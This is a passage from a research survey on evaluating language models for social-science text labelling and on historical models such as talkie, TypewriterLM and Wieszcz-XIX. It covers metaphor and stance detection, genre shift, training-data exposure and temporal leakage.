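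Besides labelling tone, Card and colleagues measured how far members of Congress spoke of immigrants as if they were animals, cargo, disease, a flood, machines or vermin. They took each sentence that mentions immigrants, removed the mention and had BERT predict the missing word. In "the tendency of ... to flock together", BERT gives some probability to "sheep", "birds" and other animals. The sum of these probabilities is the sentence's score for the animal metaphor. To check the scores, three of the researchers read a sample of sentences and judged whether an animal word would fit the gap. Their agreement was moderate (alpha 0.59), and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with the logarithm of BERT's probabilities. They did this check only for the animal metaphor.

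BERT's training text was mostly modern English, so its predictions for a sentence from 1890 may be poor. The study's main comparisons avoid much of this problem by staying within one period, so any general weakness in BERT's handling of old prose affects both sides. Around 1900, the metaphors were slightly more common in sentences about Chinese immigrants than in those about Europeans. Over the past two decades, they were more common for Mexicans than for Europeans, and in speeches by Republicans than in those by Democrats. A graph of metaphor use over 140 years compares different periods, so that weakness could distort the trend.

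Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, looked for seven metaphors in American tweets from 2018 and 2019: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Only animals, vermin and water closely match categories used for Congress. A language model lists the metaphorical words in a tweet and assigns each to a concept. A concept's first score is its number of metaphorical words divided by the natural logarithm of one more than the tweet's length in words. A six-word tweet with one water metaphor scores 1/ln 7, or 0.51. They then add the similarity between the tweet's embedding and the average embedding of short sentences such as "they flood in", which can pick up a metaphor that no single word expresses.

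For the test, crowd workers labelled 1,600 tweets, with about eight people judging each one. Their agreement was low (alpha 0.32), although Mendelsohn and Budak had reached 0.67 between themselves on a trial set of 80 tweets. They expected low agreement from the crowd workers because people differ in what they recognise as a metaphor. They used the share of annotators who saw a metaphor in a tweet as the correct answer for that tweet.

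Scores are given as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen metaphorical tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-metaphorical one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best system, based on GPT-4-Turbo, reached 0.75 when a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its annotators had said so. It scored 0.70 with a threshold of 10% and 0.86 with a threshold of 80%. The model and the tweets were the same each time, so changing the definition of a metaphorical tweet moved the score by 0.16. The score also varied by metaphor. At the 30% threshold, it was 0.84 for animals but only 0.69 for physical pressure, as in "a strained system".

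In *Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages*, Mets, Karjus and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could classify the stance of sentences in Estonian news as for immigration, against it or neutral. The sentences came from a mainstream media group and a radical-right portal, and two graduate students labelled 7,345 of them. An encoder model trained on Estonian and fine-tuned on these labels had a macro-F1 of 0.66. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 0.65 without any labelled examples. Both were better at recognising opposition to immigration than support for it.

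| | Card and colleagues | Mendelsohn and Budak | Mets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Speeches in Congress, 1880–2020 | American tweets, 2018–2019 | Estonian news, 2015–2022 |
| Unit | Sentence that mentions immigrants | Whole tweet | Sentence with a migration keyword |
| Question | Would an animal word fit here? | Does the tweet evoke animals, water, war and so on? | For immigration, against it or neutral? |
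| Annotators | Three of the researchers | About eight crowd workers per tweet | Two graduate students |
| Agreement | Alpha 0.59 | Alpha 0.32 | Kappa 0.66 and 0.69, in checks by a third person |
| Best result | Correlation 0.73 | ROC-AUC 0.75 | Macro-F1 0.66 |
| Result of guessing | 0 | 0.5 | About 0.33 |

The best results look alike, but they are on different scales. The closest to a fair comparison is between the correlations for animal metaphors, which were 0.73 for BERT on the speeches and 0.62 for GPT-4-Turbo on the tweets. This difference doesn't establish that tweets are harder than 140 years of speeches. BERT calculates almost exactly how well an animal word would fit a gap, whereas the crowd workers judged whether a whole tweet brought animals to mind. Their labels were also less consistent, which lowers the correlation any model can reach.

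The labels can even suggest opposite attitudes to immigrants. One tweet complains that officials treat immigrants inhumanely: "they cage them like animals". Mendelsohn and Budak count this as an animal metaphor because they instruct annotators to ignore the author's stance. Under the Estonian scheme it would probably count as support for immigrants. Mets and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch when they fine-tuned their encoder on an existing set of Estonian paragraphs labelled for positive or negative sentiment. It scored 0.49 on the stance test instead of 0.66. Some of that drop may come from the different paragraphs, but a sentence can also support refugees in a very negative tone.

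Even with the same texts and the same question, the choice of annotators can change the result. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, had models label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing, right-wing or neutral. GPT-4o's F1 for neutral sentences was 0.64 when scored against political scientists' labels and 0.28 when scored against crowd workers' labels. The difference of 0.36 is larger than either effect in the invented table.

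Giving annotators one set of rules for both genres solves only part of the problem. In *Modeling Framing in Immigration Discourse on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens (2021) labelled how tweets frame immigration, for example as a matter of crime or of fairness. They started from other researchers' rules for news and had to revise them. A news story usually states its frame openly, whereas a tweet calling to "drive immigrants out" hints at criminality without mentioning it. The researchers told annotators to read every tweet literally and count only what was explicit. Their model then made errors by inferring too much, such as labelling "Stop immigration" as a claim that immigrants threaten public order, which may well be what the writer meant.

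The same literal rule would rarely matter for a 500-word article, where the writer has room to explain. So annotators can follow the same instructions in two genres and still leave out far more of the intended meaning in one.

### Training on one genre and testing on another

Several recent experiments change the genre while keeping the test texts within a few years of one another. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest numbers. The researchers sorted parliamentary speeches, mostly from 2015 to 2022, into 21 policy topics and a category for everything else. GPT-4o labelled about 30,000 speeches from 29 European parliaments, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of the multilingual encoder XLM-R on those labels. For the test set, an expert annotator labelled 824 to 876 other speeches in each of four languages.

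They compared their classifier with others that an earlier project had fine-tuned from XLM-R on human-labelled texts of various genres. The table gives the macro-F1 on the speeches for some of these classifiers.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | English | Average of English, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches from the same collection as the test | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Party programmes | 0.64 | 0.62 |
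| Parliamentary speeches from the earlier project | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| News media | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Social media | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Budgets | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues conclude that the differences mainly reflect how similar the training texts are to the test texts. That is broadly right, but similarity involves more than genre. The earlier project's classifier for parliamentary speeches was also trained on that genre, yet it scored 0.08 lower in English than the new one and did no better than the classifier trained on party programmes. The source of the labels, the languages and the years covered by the training texts could all have contributed to the 0.08 gap. GPT-4o also helped to select the test speeches, which may favour a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels.

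The earlier project's classifiers therefore give a better estimate of the genre effect. In English, training on news or social media lowered scores by 0.07 compared with training on parliamentary speeches. Averaged over the four languages, the drop was 0.04 for news and 0.08 for social media. Even these figures are approximate, because the training sets also differ in size and date.

Unlabelled text from the right genre helped much less than labelled text. Further pretraining on 1.72 billion words of parliamentary proceedings raised the new classifier's English score only from 0.68 to 0.70, and in Bosnian it lowered the score slightly. Longpre and colleagues, and Ushio and Camacho-Collados, found the same pattern when the period changed.

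The drop was larger in Ncib's study of economic ideology. An encoder fine-tuned on 1,000 manifesto sentences was tested on sentences from other parts of the manifestos, where its F1 scores were 0.66 for left-wing, 0.57 for neutral and 0.49 for right-wing sentences. On 900 sentences from speeches in the House of Commons, the scores were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.26. Macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.42. But political scientists had labelled the manifestos and Ncib alone labelled the speeches, so some of the fall could come from a different idea of what counts as right-wing.

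A single genre, such as tweets, can also be too broad a category to be useful. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites an earlier finding that classifiers of political leaning were more than 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65% accurate on tweets by ordinary users. Politicians often signal their side, while an ordinary user's tweets may contain too little evidence for a person or a model to judge.

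Prompted models need no labelled examples from either genre, but their instructions can differ between genres. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports on systems that place political texts on a scale by scoring each sentence and averaging the results. It describes European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies as harder than the other texts. On these speeches, a system called JEV reached 0.81 and the older GPT-4o reached 0.93. But the speeches were in their original languages, and the prompt described the scale for the speeches and not for the British manifestos, so a difference between the two can't be attributed to genre alone. With only about 35 speeches, one or two unusual ones could also change the result.

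### A benchmark from the social sciences

Researchers could run crossed tests more easily if somebody collected existing labelled texts in one place, with their dates and genres. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (May 2026) began to do this for French with *BenCSSmark*. They argue that social scientists produce dozens of carefully labelled datasets a year, but that developers rarely test language models on them. The benchmark is part of Pantagruel, a project to build French language models. Its 27 datasets so far cover national newspapers, radio and television, politicians' speeches, party manifestos, tweets, Wikipedia pages and research abstracts.

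The benchmark uses tasks that social scientists needed for their own work, such as telling hateful tweets to politicians from merely critical ones, finding promises of reform in manifestos, and recognising when a radio commentator predicts the political future. For many tasks it includes the expert's labels, and for some it includes every annotator's answer as well as the agreed one, so that researchers can study disagreement.

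One pair of datasets comes close to a crossed design, lacking only old radio commentary. Four research assistants looked for appeals to majority opinion ("most people agree that...") in 900 paragraphs of radio commentary from 2017 to 2023 and in 900 paragraphs of politicians' speeches from 1974 to 2022. Comparing the radio texts with speeches from 2017 onwards would change only the genre, and comparing those speeches with ones from the 1970s would change only the period. However, if the speech paragraphs are spread evenly over the years, only about 110 of them date from 2017 or later.

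For the other tasks, the datasets match less well across genres. The immigration dataset has 1,601 newspaper paragraphs from 2000 to 2019, all labelled by one expert, but there is no equivalent for speeches or tweets. Newspapers and tweets both have topic labels, but with 13 categories for newspapers and 24 for tweets. Some newspaper datasets run from 1945 to 2018, which would allow tests across seven decades within one genre.

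No dataset in the benchmark goes back further than 1945. Chatelain and colleagues say that earlier texts would be particularly valuable because of their archaic vocabulary and shifting social categories. The benchmark would also need three things to support comparisons over time: the same question in a second genre from the same years, annotators who work on both genres, and enough dated passages in each decade. The benchmark is closed for now because many of its texts are under copyright or contain personal information. This makes it harder for outsiders to use but lowers the risk that developers train on the answers.

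Chatelain and colleagues also object to the crossed design itself. They think a social scientist would hardly regard finding frames in today's social media posts as the same task as finding them in newspapers from the early 20th century. If so, the design doesn't hold the question constant. The objection is strong for frames that belong to a particular time, such as immigrants as a burden on the welfare state, but much weaker for an appeal to majority opinion, which a speaker could make in any century. Researchers can partly check whether a question carries over by having specialists apply the same rules to old and new texts. If the specialists disagree far more often about the old texts, the rules probably don't fit them.

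### Courtesy, quotation, irony and unsigned reports

Regular readers of a genre allow for its conventions, such as courtesy in parliament, without thinking. A British MP about to attack a policy may begin by thanking "my right honourable friend" for a thoughtful answer. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used a classifier to score the tone of speeches in 28 parliaments, and it rated British debates more positive than those elsewhere on most topics. They suggest that British parliamentary culture or a different relationship with the media could be responsible. A simpler possibility is that the classifier scores politeness as approval. Rescoring a sample of British speeches with the courtesies removed would show how much of the difference the courtesies explain.

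Procedural remarks cause a similar problem. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), a classifier predicted a speaker's party from the speech, with an F1 barely above 0.1 for two parties. Many speeches of fewer than 30 tokens consisted mostly of formal phrases that members of any party would use. Leaving these speeches out improved the scores, most for the smaller parties, whose members spoke formally more often. A comparison between parliament and the press would therefore depend on how many procedural remarks the researchers kept.

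Quotation is harder to filter out. One of the tweets that scored highest for the vermin metaphor reads "The president thinks immigrants are an infestation", but its author was criticising the president. Mendelsohn and Budak repeatedly found liberal writers quoting metaphors to criticise them, and also turning metaphors against opponents, as in a tweet that called Melania Trump a "tick". The infestation tweet's high score is correct because their rules ignore stance. A stance classifier would be wrong to label it hostile to immigrants, and models often made this kind of mistake with the German debates.

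How much text a model is given at a time affects how often quotation misleads it. Newspapers usually name the person they are quoting, but the name may be in the previous sentence. Mets and colleagues used single sentences, partly because a paragraph can contain several stances. Their annotators and models both had trouble with reported opinions, and the researchers suggest that paragraphs might work better for these. A parliamentary transcript may have no quotation marks when a member mimics an opponent.

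Recognising irony also depends on knowing who is speaking. Sarcasm was one reason the Estonian classifier confused support with opposition. In one sentence, a writer calls somebody "thoroughly Europhile and globalist". The annotators labelled it as opposed to immigration because "globalist" is an insult among the radical right. In a different newspaper, the same words could be neutral or even friendly. Researchers could test how much knowing the publisher matters by giving the model each sentence with and without the publisher's name. In a crossed design, they would have to supply the name for both genres, or the extra information would look like an effect of genre.

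Readers of old newspapers often don't know who is speaking. Many articles had no byline, and an unsigned paragraph could have been written by the editor, a local reporter or a news agency in another city. In the Ashburton Guardian's item of 1893, the hostility is the Trades Council's. A model asked for the item's stance could reasonably answer "hostile", but the newspaper may have shared that hostility or may only have been filling a column.

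The closest test material in *BenCSSmark* is a set of 10,633 sentences from French newspapers of 1945 to 2018, in which annotators marked quotations that have no named source. For older newspapers, researchers could ask the model whose opinion a passage reports as well as what that opinion is. They could also add a phrase such as "the council said" to every sentence of a reported resolution. If the model's labels then changed, its errors would come from losing track of the speaker, not from the English of 1893.

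## Whether the texts are new to the model, and models trained only on old text

A model that correctly interprets a newspaper item from 1893 may be applying what it learned from modern English, or it may have read that item and thousands of others from the same decade during training. The score is the same in both cases, but only the first would show that the model can generalise to unfamiliar text.

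Much of the material in these tests, or close copies of it, is probably in the models' training data (called exposure here), because so many old books, newspapers and parliamentary debates are online and out of copyright. Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard Library, contains 242 billion tokens. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) estimate in *Introducing talkie* that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text to train their own models. Developers of ordinary models can use the same sources, and many don't publish what they used.

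A model can be trained on a text without seeing the answers it is later tested on. GloBERTise, for example, missed half of the event tokens in the Dutch archive it was trained on. Training on a text helps more when the answer is part of the text itself, as when a model has to predict the next word, fill a gap or recall a fact.

### Asking for a missing name

Researchers who can't search a model's training data can check whether the model supplies details that nobody could infer without having seen the text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 866 questions about English writing between 1831 and 1930, with answers drawn from 187 texts. Underwood and colleagues first picked books at random from Institutional Books, rejected well-known authors who are often quoted online, and then added texts from less familiar perspectives.

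For the exposure check, they picked 16 of the books that contained invented or very obscure names. They removed 60 of these names, gave four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and two open models) a 100-word passage around each gap, and asked for the missing name. None of the models gave a correct answer in 240 tries.

A model may recognise a name that it can't produce, so Underwood and colleagues repeated the test as multiple choice. If exposure helped, a model should have done better on benchmark questions from the books whose names it recognised. Across 64 model-book pairs, the correlation between name recognition and benchmark performance was −0.014, or practically zero.

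These results make it unlikely that the four models had memorised the books word for word. They are weaker evidence that the books were absent from the training data. A model trained once on a book may not retain a minor character's name, but it may still have learned something from the author's vocabulary and arguments.

The check also lacks a positive control, meaning a model known to have trained on the books. TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), could serve as one. Institutional Books supplied 97.7% of its training text, so it probably trained on many of the books printed by 1913. If TypewriterLM couldn't supply the names either, a score of zero would reveal little about whether a model had trained on the books. Underwood and colleagues ran the check only on modern models. They left out talkie, Levine and colleagues' model, although it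 had the best likelihood scores on *Chronologic* and may have trained on some of the same books.

The estimate is also rough because it rests on only sixteen books. Even if all 64 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.26 to 0.23, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from exposure. A result for little-quoted authors also does not carry over to authors as famous as Manzoni.

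Anyone who has the training text can search it for copies. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Szymon Kocur calculated what share of the five-word sequences in each held-out Polish document also occurred in the training set. A program had already removed near-identical documents, yet 51 of 2,944 held-out documents shared at least 90% of their sequences with the training set. These were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice and books that two libraries had scanned. Kocur moved 180 documents with an overlap of half or more into the training set.

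That search misses a second edition in different spelling. If every fifth word is spelled differently, no five-word sequence matches, even though the two editions have the same content.

Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to build a truly secret test set from historical texts, because the past is finite and much of it is already public. They publish only a sample of their questions and recommend that historical benchmarks let researchers exclude particular volumes from training. Excluding volumes helps people who train their own models, but not historians who use commercial ones.

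### talkie and its modern twin

Another way around the problem is to test a historical language model, trained only on text from before a cutoff date, on modern text, which is out of distribution for it. Its developers know what text it was trained on, and a question about a later invention can't be in the training data as long as nothing written after the cutoff was included.

A modern model's training data contains a good deal of old text, but a historical model's should contain no modern text. Today's news therefore differs more from the training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff than the Ashburton Guardian does from a current model's.

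In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired. They also used FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, to train a comparison model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

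The twin did better on standard tests overall. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was weaker on knowledge. Removing questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

The rest of the gap may have causes other than old language, because the twin's web text has no scanning errors and covers different subjects. Levine and colleagues trained small experimental models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With equal computation, models trained on ordinary OCR text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%. A second twin, trained on web text with artificial scanning errors, would show how much of talkie's disadvantage comes from the scans.

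Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" were to talkie, in bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The graph has no modern model for comparison, so descriptions of later events may be harder for any model to predict.

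### Writing Python without having seen a computer

Levine and colleagues tested whether models with no training text about digital computers could write Python when given examples. They gave talkie and smaller historical models problems from HumanEval, a programming test, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

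The historical models did far worse than web-trained models of the same design, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write a function that undoes the shift. talkie copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

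Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but changing one character of a nearby function was enough to solve the problem, and 100 attempts at copying that function will produce many small variations. Solving problems where the inverse needs several coordinated changes would be stronger evidence.

After extensive modern training, talkie was only slightly worse at programming than its web-trained twin. *talkie-1930-coder*, by ricdomolm, describes a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 step-by-step records of software repairs. It solved an average of 20 of 446 real programming problems (4.48%) over five runs. The twin, with the same fine-tuning, solved an average of about 26 (5.75%) over three runs.

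The difference of six problems is small, given that talkie's own results varied from 16 to 23. Pretraining on the web, which includes computer code, apparently gave the twin little advantage after so much fine-tuning. But both models failed more than 94% of the problems, so the test may be too hard to show a real difference in ability.

### TypewriterLM and 2,344 events

TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues released in June 2026, has an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, most of them from the 19th century. Apart from Institutional Books, the collection includes British Library books (1.7%), Hansard (0.4%), scientific papers and Old Bailey trial records. Because they had so little text, Luo and colleagues went through the collection about 2.6 times in training. They also built a new tokeniser from the old texts, since an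 existing one would have contained pieces of modern words.

One test of the cutoff used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines, and measured how poorly several models predicted each description and its year. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, where a higher number means worse prediction. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60.

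Luo and colleagues included the modern comparison that the "On This Day" test lacked. Surprise for Llama 3.1 8B stayed nearly flat for events from the 18th century onwards, falling slightly for more recent periods. It then rose from an average of 0.86 to 1.21 for events after the model's 2023 cutoff. Only 38 events fall in that period, but the pattern suggests that surprise depends on each model's cutoff rather than on something peculiar to 20th-century events.

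The rise must come from unfamiliar names, words and facts rather than a change in prose style, because all the descriptions are in modern English, whichever century they describe.

In a second test, the models had to explain an event and give its year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, selected 1,744 events it could answer questions about and then graded the historical models' replies. Under the strict rule, a reply needed the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. The instruction-tuned version of talkie met this standard for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the version without that tuning did so for 2.9%. TypewriterLM's best result was 6.2%. A model may therefore have read about an event and still be unable to explain it when asked, which is another reason to doubt that failing to recall a detail proves the model never saw it.

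### Four scores on school science

Luo and colleagues also compared historical and modern models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 260 billion tokens, before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
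| GPT-2 XL | Modern, up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern, up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Talkie's lead of 12.5 points over TypewriterLM could come from its 17 more years of science, its size or its larger and more varied training data. It has nearly twice as many parameters and almost five times as much text, including newspapers and scientific journals that TypewriterLM mostly lacks. GPT-2 XL beat TypewriterLM with about a fifth of the parameters, which suggests that modern web text is better preparation for this test. That result doesn't show whether the reason is newer science, cleaner text or the modern wording of the questions. Qwen3-4B learned from much more text than GPT-2 XL, and that text may include the ARC questions, which have been public since 2018.

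To separate subject from wording, Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. They first removed questions that depend on modern knowledge, leaving 5,362 about activities such as cooking and fishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote 2,048 of these in the style and setting of an earlier age. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table includes GPT-1900, a smaller historical model trained on text up to 1900.

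| Model | All questions | Modern subjects removed | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern subjects changed the scores little. Rewriting the questions lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 30 points to 14. That comparison is approximate because the last two columns cover different numbers of questions, but Luo and colleagues confirmed the direction of the changes by comparing the same 2,048 questions in both forms.

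Qwen3-4B's score could have fallen partly because its training data included the original questions but not the rewritten ones. That can't explain why GPT-2 XL, which is older than HellaSwag, lost 7 points. The more likely cause is that each kind of model does better on the kind of English it was trained on. Qwen3-4B still had the highest score on the rewritten questions, with less than a third of talkie's parameters.

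The study includes no such rewritten version of ARC-Easy, so the four ARC-Easy scores mix the effects of wording, scientific knowledge, model size and training text.

### How later knowledge gets in

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after a historical language model's cutoff reaches the model. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues also found that the 13-billion-parameter version contained details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

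Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie doubted there would be a second world war. A leaked fact can evidently affect one answer and not another, so a few questions can't rule out leakage.

A wrong catalogue date can let a modern book into the training data, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Series cause a less obvious problem, because a catalogue may give the starting year for the whole series, so later volumes pass the date filter. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a probable source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*,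 which started in 1789.

Attempts to improve transcription can make leakage worse. Levine and colleagues found that modern image-reading models transcribe old pages more accurately than older OCR software but sometimes insert modern facts, so they are developing their own OCR system for historical text.

Teaching a historical model to answer questions is another source of leakage, because the usual training examples come from modern people or models. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in lists like those in modern web articles.

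Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule. Every word in a training answer, apart from function words such as "the", had to come from a passage written before 1913. But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a lighter filter. GPT-5-nano labels each training example as timeless or not, and the developers discard any that mention real events, real people or specific dates. Luo and colleagues argue that removing facts isn't enough, because modern phrasing and word meanings remain. A linguist who studies usage needs a model without later facts or later phrasing, but an economist who tests forecasts mainly needs one without later facts.

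A single leaked document would invalidate some experiments. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the training data included even one physics textbook from the 1920s, a correct answer would not show that the model had discovered the theory itself.

### Fine-tuning a modern model on old text

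Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, compared training models from scratch on old text with fine-tuning a modern model on it. They divided books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million training tokens for each. For each period, they trained a model of 345 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on the same text.

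Their test used the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. They took example sentences with the word at the end, removed it, and counted a success if the word was among a model's first 100 guesses. Leakage is the success rate on senses that first appeared after the model's period. A better model guesses more words of every kind, so they also divided this rate by the success rate on earlier senses:

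normalised leakage = success on later senses / success on earlier senses

Suppose one model completes 20% of the earlier senses and 5% of the later ones, and another completes 60% and 45%. Their normalised leakage is 0.25 and 0.75, so the second model's relative advantage is larger on the later senses, where a historical model should do badly.

The fine-tuned models leaked more by both measures. One sentence ends with the police towing a vehicle "to a car pound", a sense of "pound" recorded from 1970. The first guess of the Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 was "pound", while the model trained from scratch on text from that period didn't have it among its first 100.

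A model can guess a word correctly without leakage. The dictionary dates the sense "silver medal" to 1960, but the model trained from scratch still ranked "silver" about twelfth in a sentence about somebody who "won three gold and a silver", probably because the word "gold" was enough of a hint.

Each model trained from scratch also had its lowest perplexity on text from its own period, and its perplexity rose steadily as the text got older or newer. But these models were weaker at grammar. On a test with modern sentences, those for the four periods from 1820 onwards scored 71% to 74%, compared with 81% to 84% for the fine-tuned models.

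Llama 3 8B has 23 times as many parameters as the small models, so the models being compared differ in size as well as training. Dividing by the success rate on earlier senses only partly corrects for the difference in size. Fittschen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small modern model of the same design as their own, but set it aside because it performed worse than both alternatives. Its leakage would be a better measure of how much knowledge from the original training remains after fine-tuning. The "pound" example is still hard to explain without knowledge from Llama's original training.

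The same calculation helps to interpret Luo and colleagues' event test, because a model that recalls almost nothing will always appear free of leakage in the raw scores. Under their relaxed rule, which didn't require the right year, talkie got credit for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after. TypewriterLM's figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Normalised leakage is 0.017 for talkie and 0.030 for TypewriterLM, so TypewriterLM leaked more in proportion to what it could recall, even though it gave fewer leaked answers. The leakage figures rest on only about nine answers from talkie and seven from TypewriterLM, some of which may be lucky guesses.

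### A test in Polish

Kocur's three *Wieszcz-XIX* models, released in October 2026, extend this work beyond English. They have 47, 107 and 349 million parameters and were trained on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text printed between 1800 and 1918. Training all three cost about $104.

The search for leakage in this collection showed that both the recorded dates of documents and the years mentioned in them can mislead. The word "hitler" appeared in 331 documents supposedly written by 1918. But an apparent "1989" in an old encyclopedia was a scanning error for 1289, and a genuine text from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to run until that year. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including some duplicates, but later found that at least 90 newer texts remained. Most were modern translations of older works, which the library had dated by the original.

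To test the models, Kocur wrote period-style sentences around 14 terms from before the cutoff and 14 from after it. The table gives surprise in bits per byte for the largest of these models and two modern Polish models.

| Model | Parameters | Period terms | Later terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 349 million | 0.89 | 3.95 | 3.06 |
| Bielik | 1.6 billion | 1.39 | 1.26 | −0.13 |
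| papuGaPT2 | 124 million | 1.50 | 1.22 | −0.28 |

The comparison crosses two kinds of model with two kinds of term. The historical model did better on period terms and much worse on later ones, so it isn't simply a worse model, which would do worse on both. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter the training text, which could have exaggerated the effect. But 14 other terms, such as the words for penicillin and helicopter, gave almost the same result (4.00).

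However, the measure responds more to unfamiliar words than to unfamiliar events. The historical model's surprise at the Polish phrase for "Second World War" was only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word in it was ordinary in 1900. Its surprise at NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, was 8.17. Low surprise at a later event therefore isn't proof of leakage, and this also applies to the English event tests.

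The model's free-form answers make the missing knowledge easier to see. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as one between dynasties. The answers are in fluent Polish and interpret the words reasonably, but they contain nothing about the actual events.

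Spelling was harder for the modern models to adapt to. Many Polish nouns could end in either "-cya" or "-cja" in this period, and only "-cja" survived. A heading announcing a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling had almost no effect on Bielik and papuGaPT2, which still used "-cja" more than 95% of the time. After four sample passages in the old spelling, the share fell to 45% for Bielik and 77% for papuGaPT2, compared with 3% for the historical model. Neither modern model follows instructions, so a chatbot might respond better to the heading.

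Kocur also compared the models on ordinary text from the period, none of which was in the historical models' training data. On scanned documents, mostly newspapers, the largest historical model averaged 1.15 bits per byte and Bielik 1.58. On literary works that a Polish online library had transcribed in modernised spelling, they scored 1.09 and 1.11 respectively.

Bielik's disadvantage almost disappeared on the transcribed texts, which suggests that much of its difficulty with the scans came from old spelling and scanning errors. But the transcribed texts are also literature instead of newspapers. They come from a public website and were held out only from the historical models, so Bielik may have been trained on them.

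## Answering and writing as someone from the period

A model labeling an old speech picks one answer from a short list, but a model writing as somebody from 1880 has to choose every word, and any of them may be wrong for the date. Nobody alive can supply an answer key, because even a historian who spots mistakes in an imitation doesn't naturally write as an army engineer did in 1861. Open questions also have many acceptable answers, so a single reference answer wouldn't cover them.

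The mistakes can be subtle. Underwood and colleagues quote an 1888 medical textbook: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model wrote instead that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase is rare before 1960. Unlike "the real cause," it also leaves room for other causes.

### Imitating the prose of 1914

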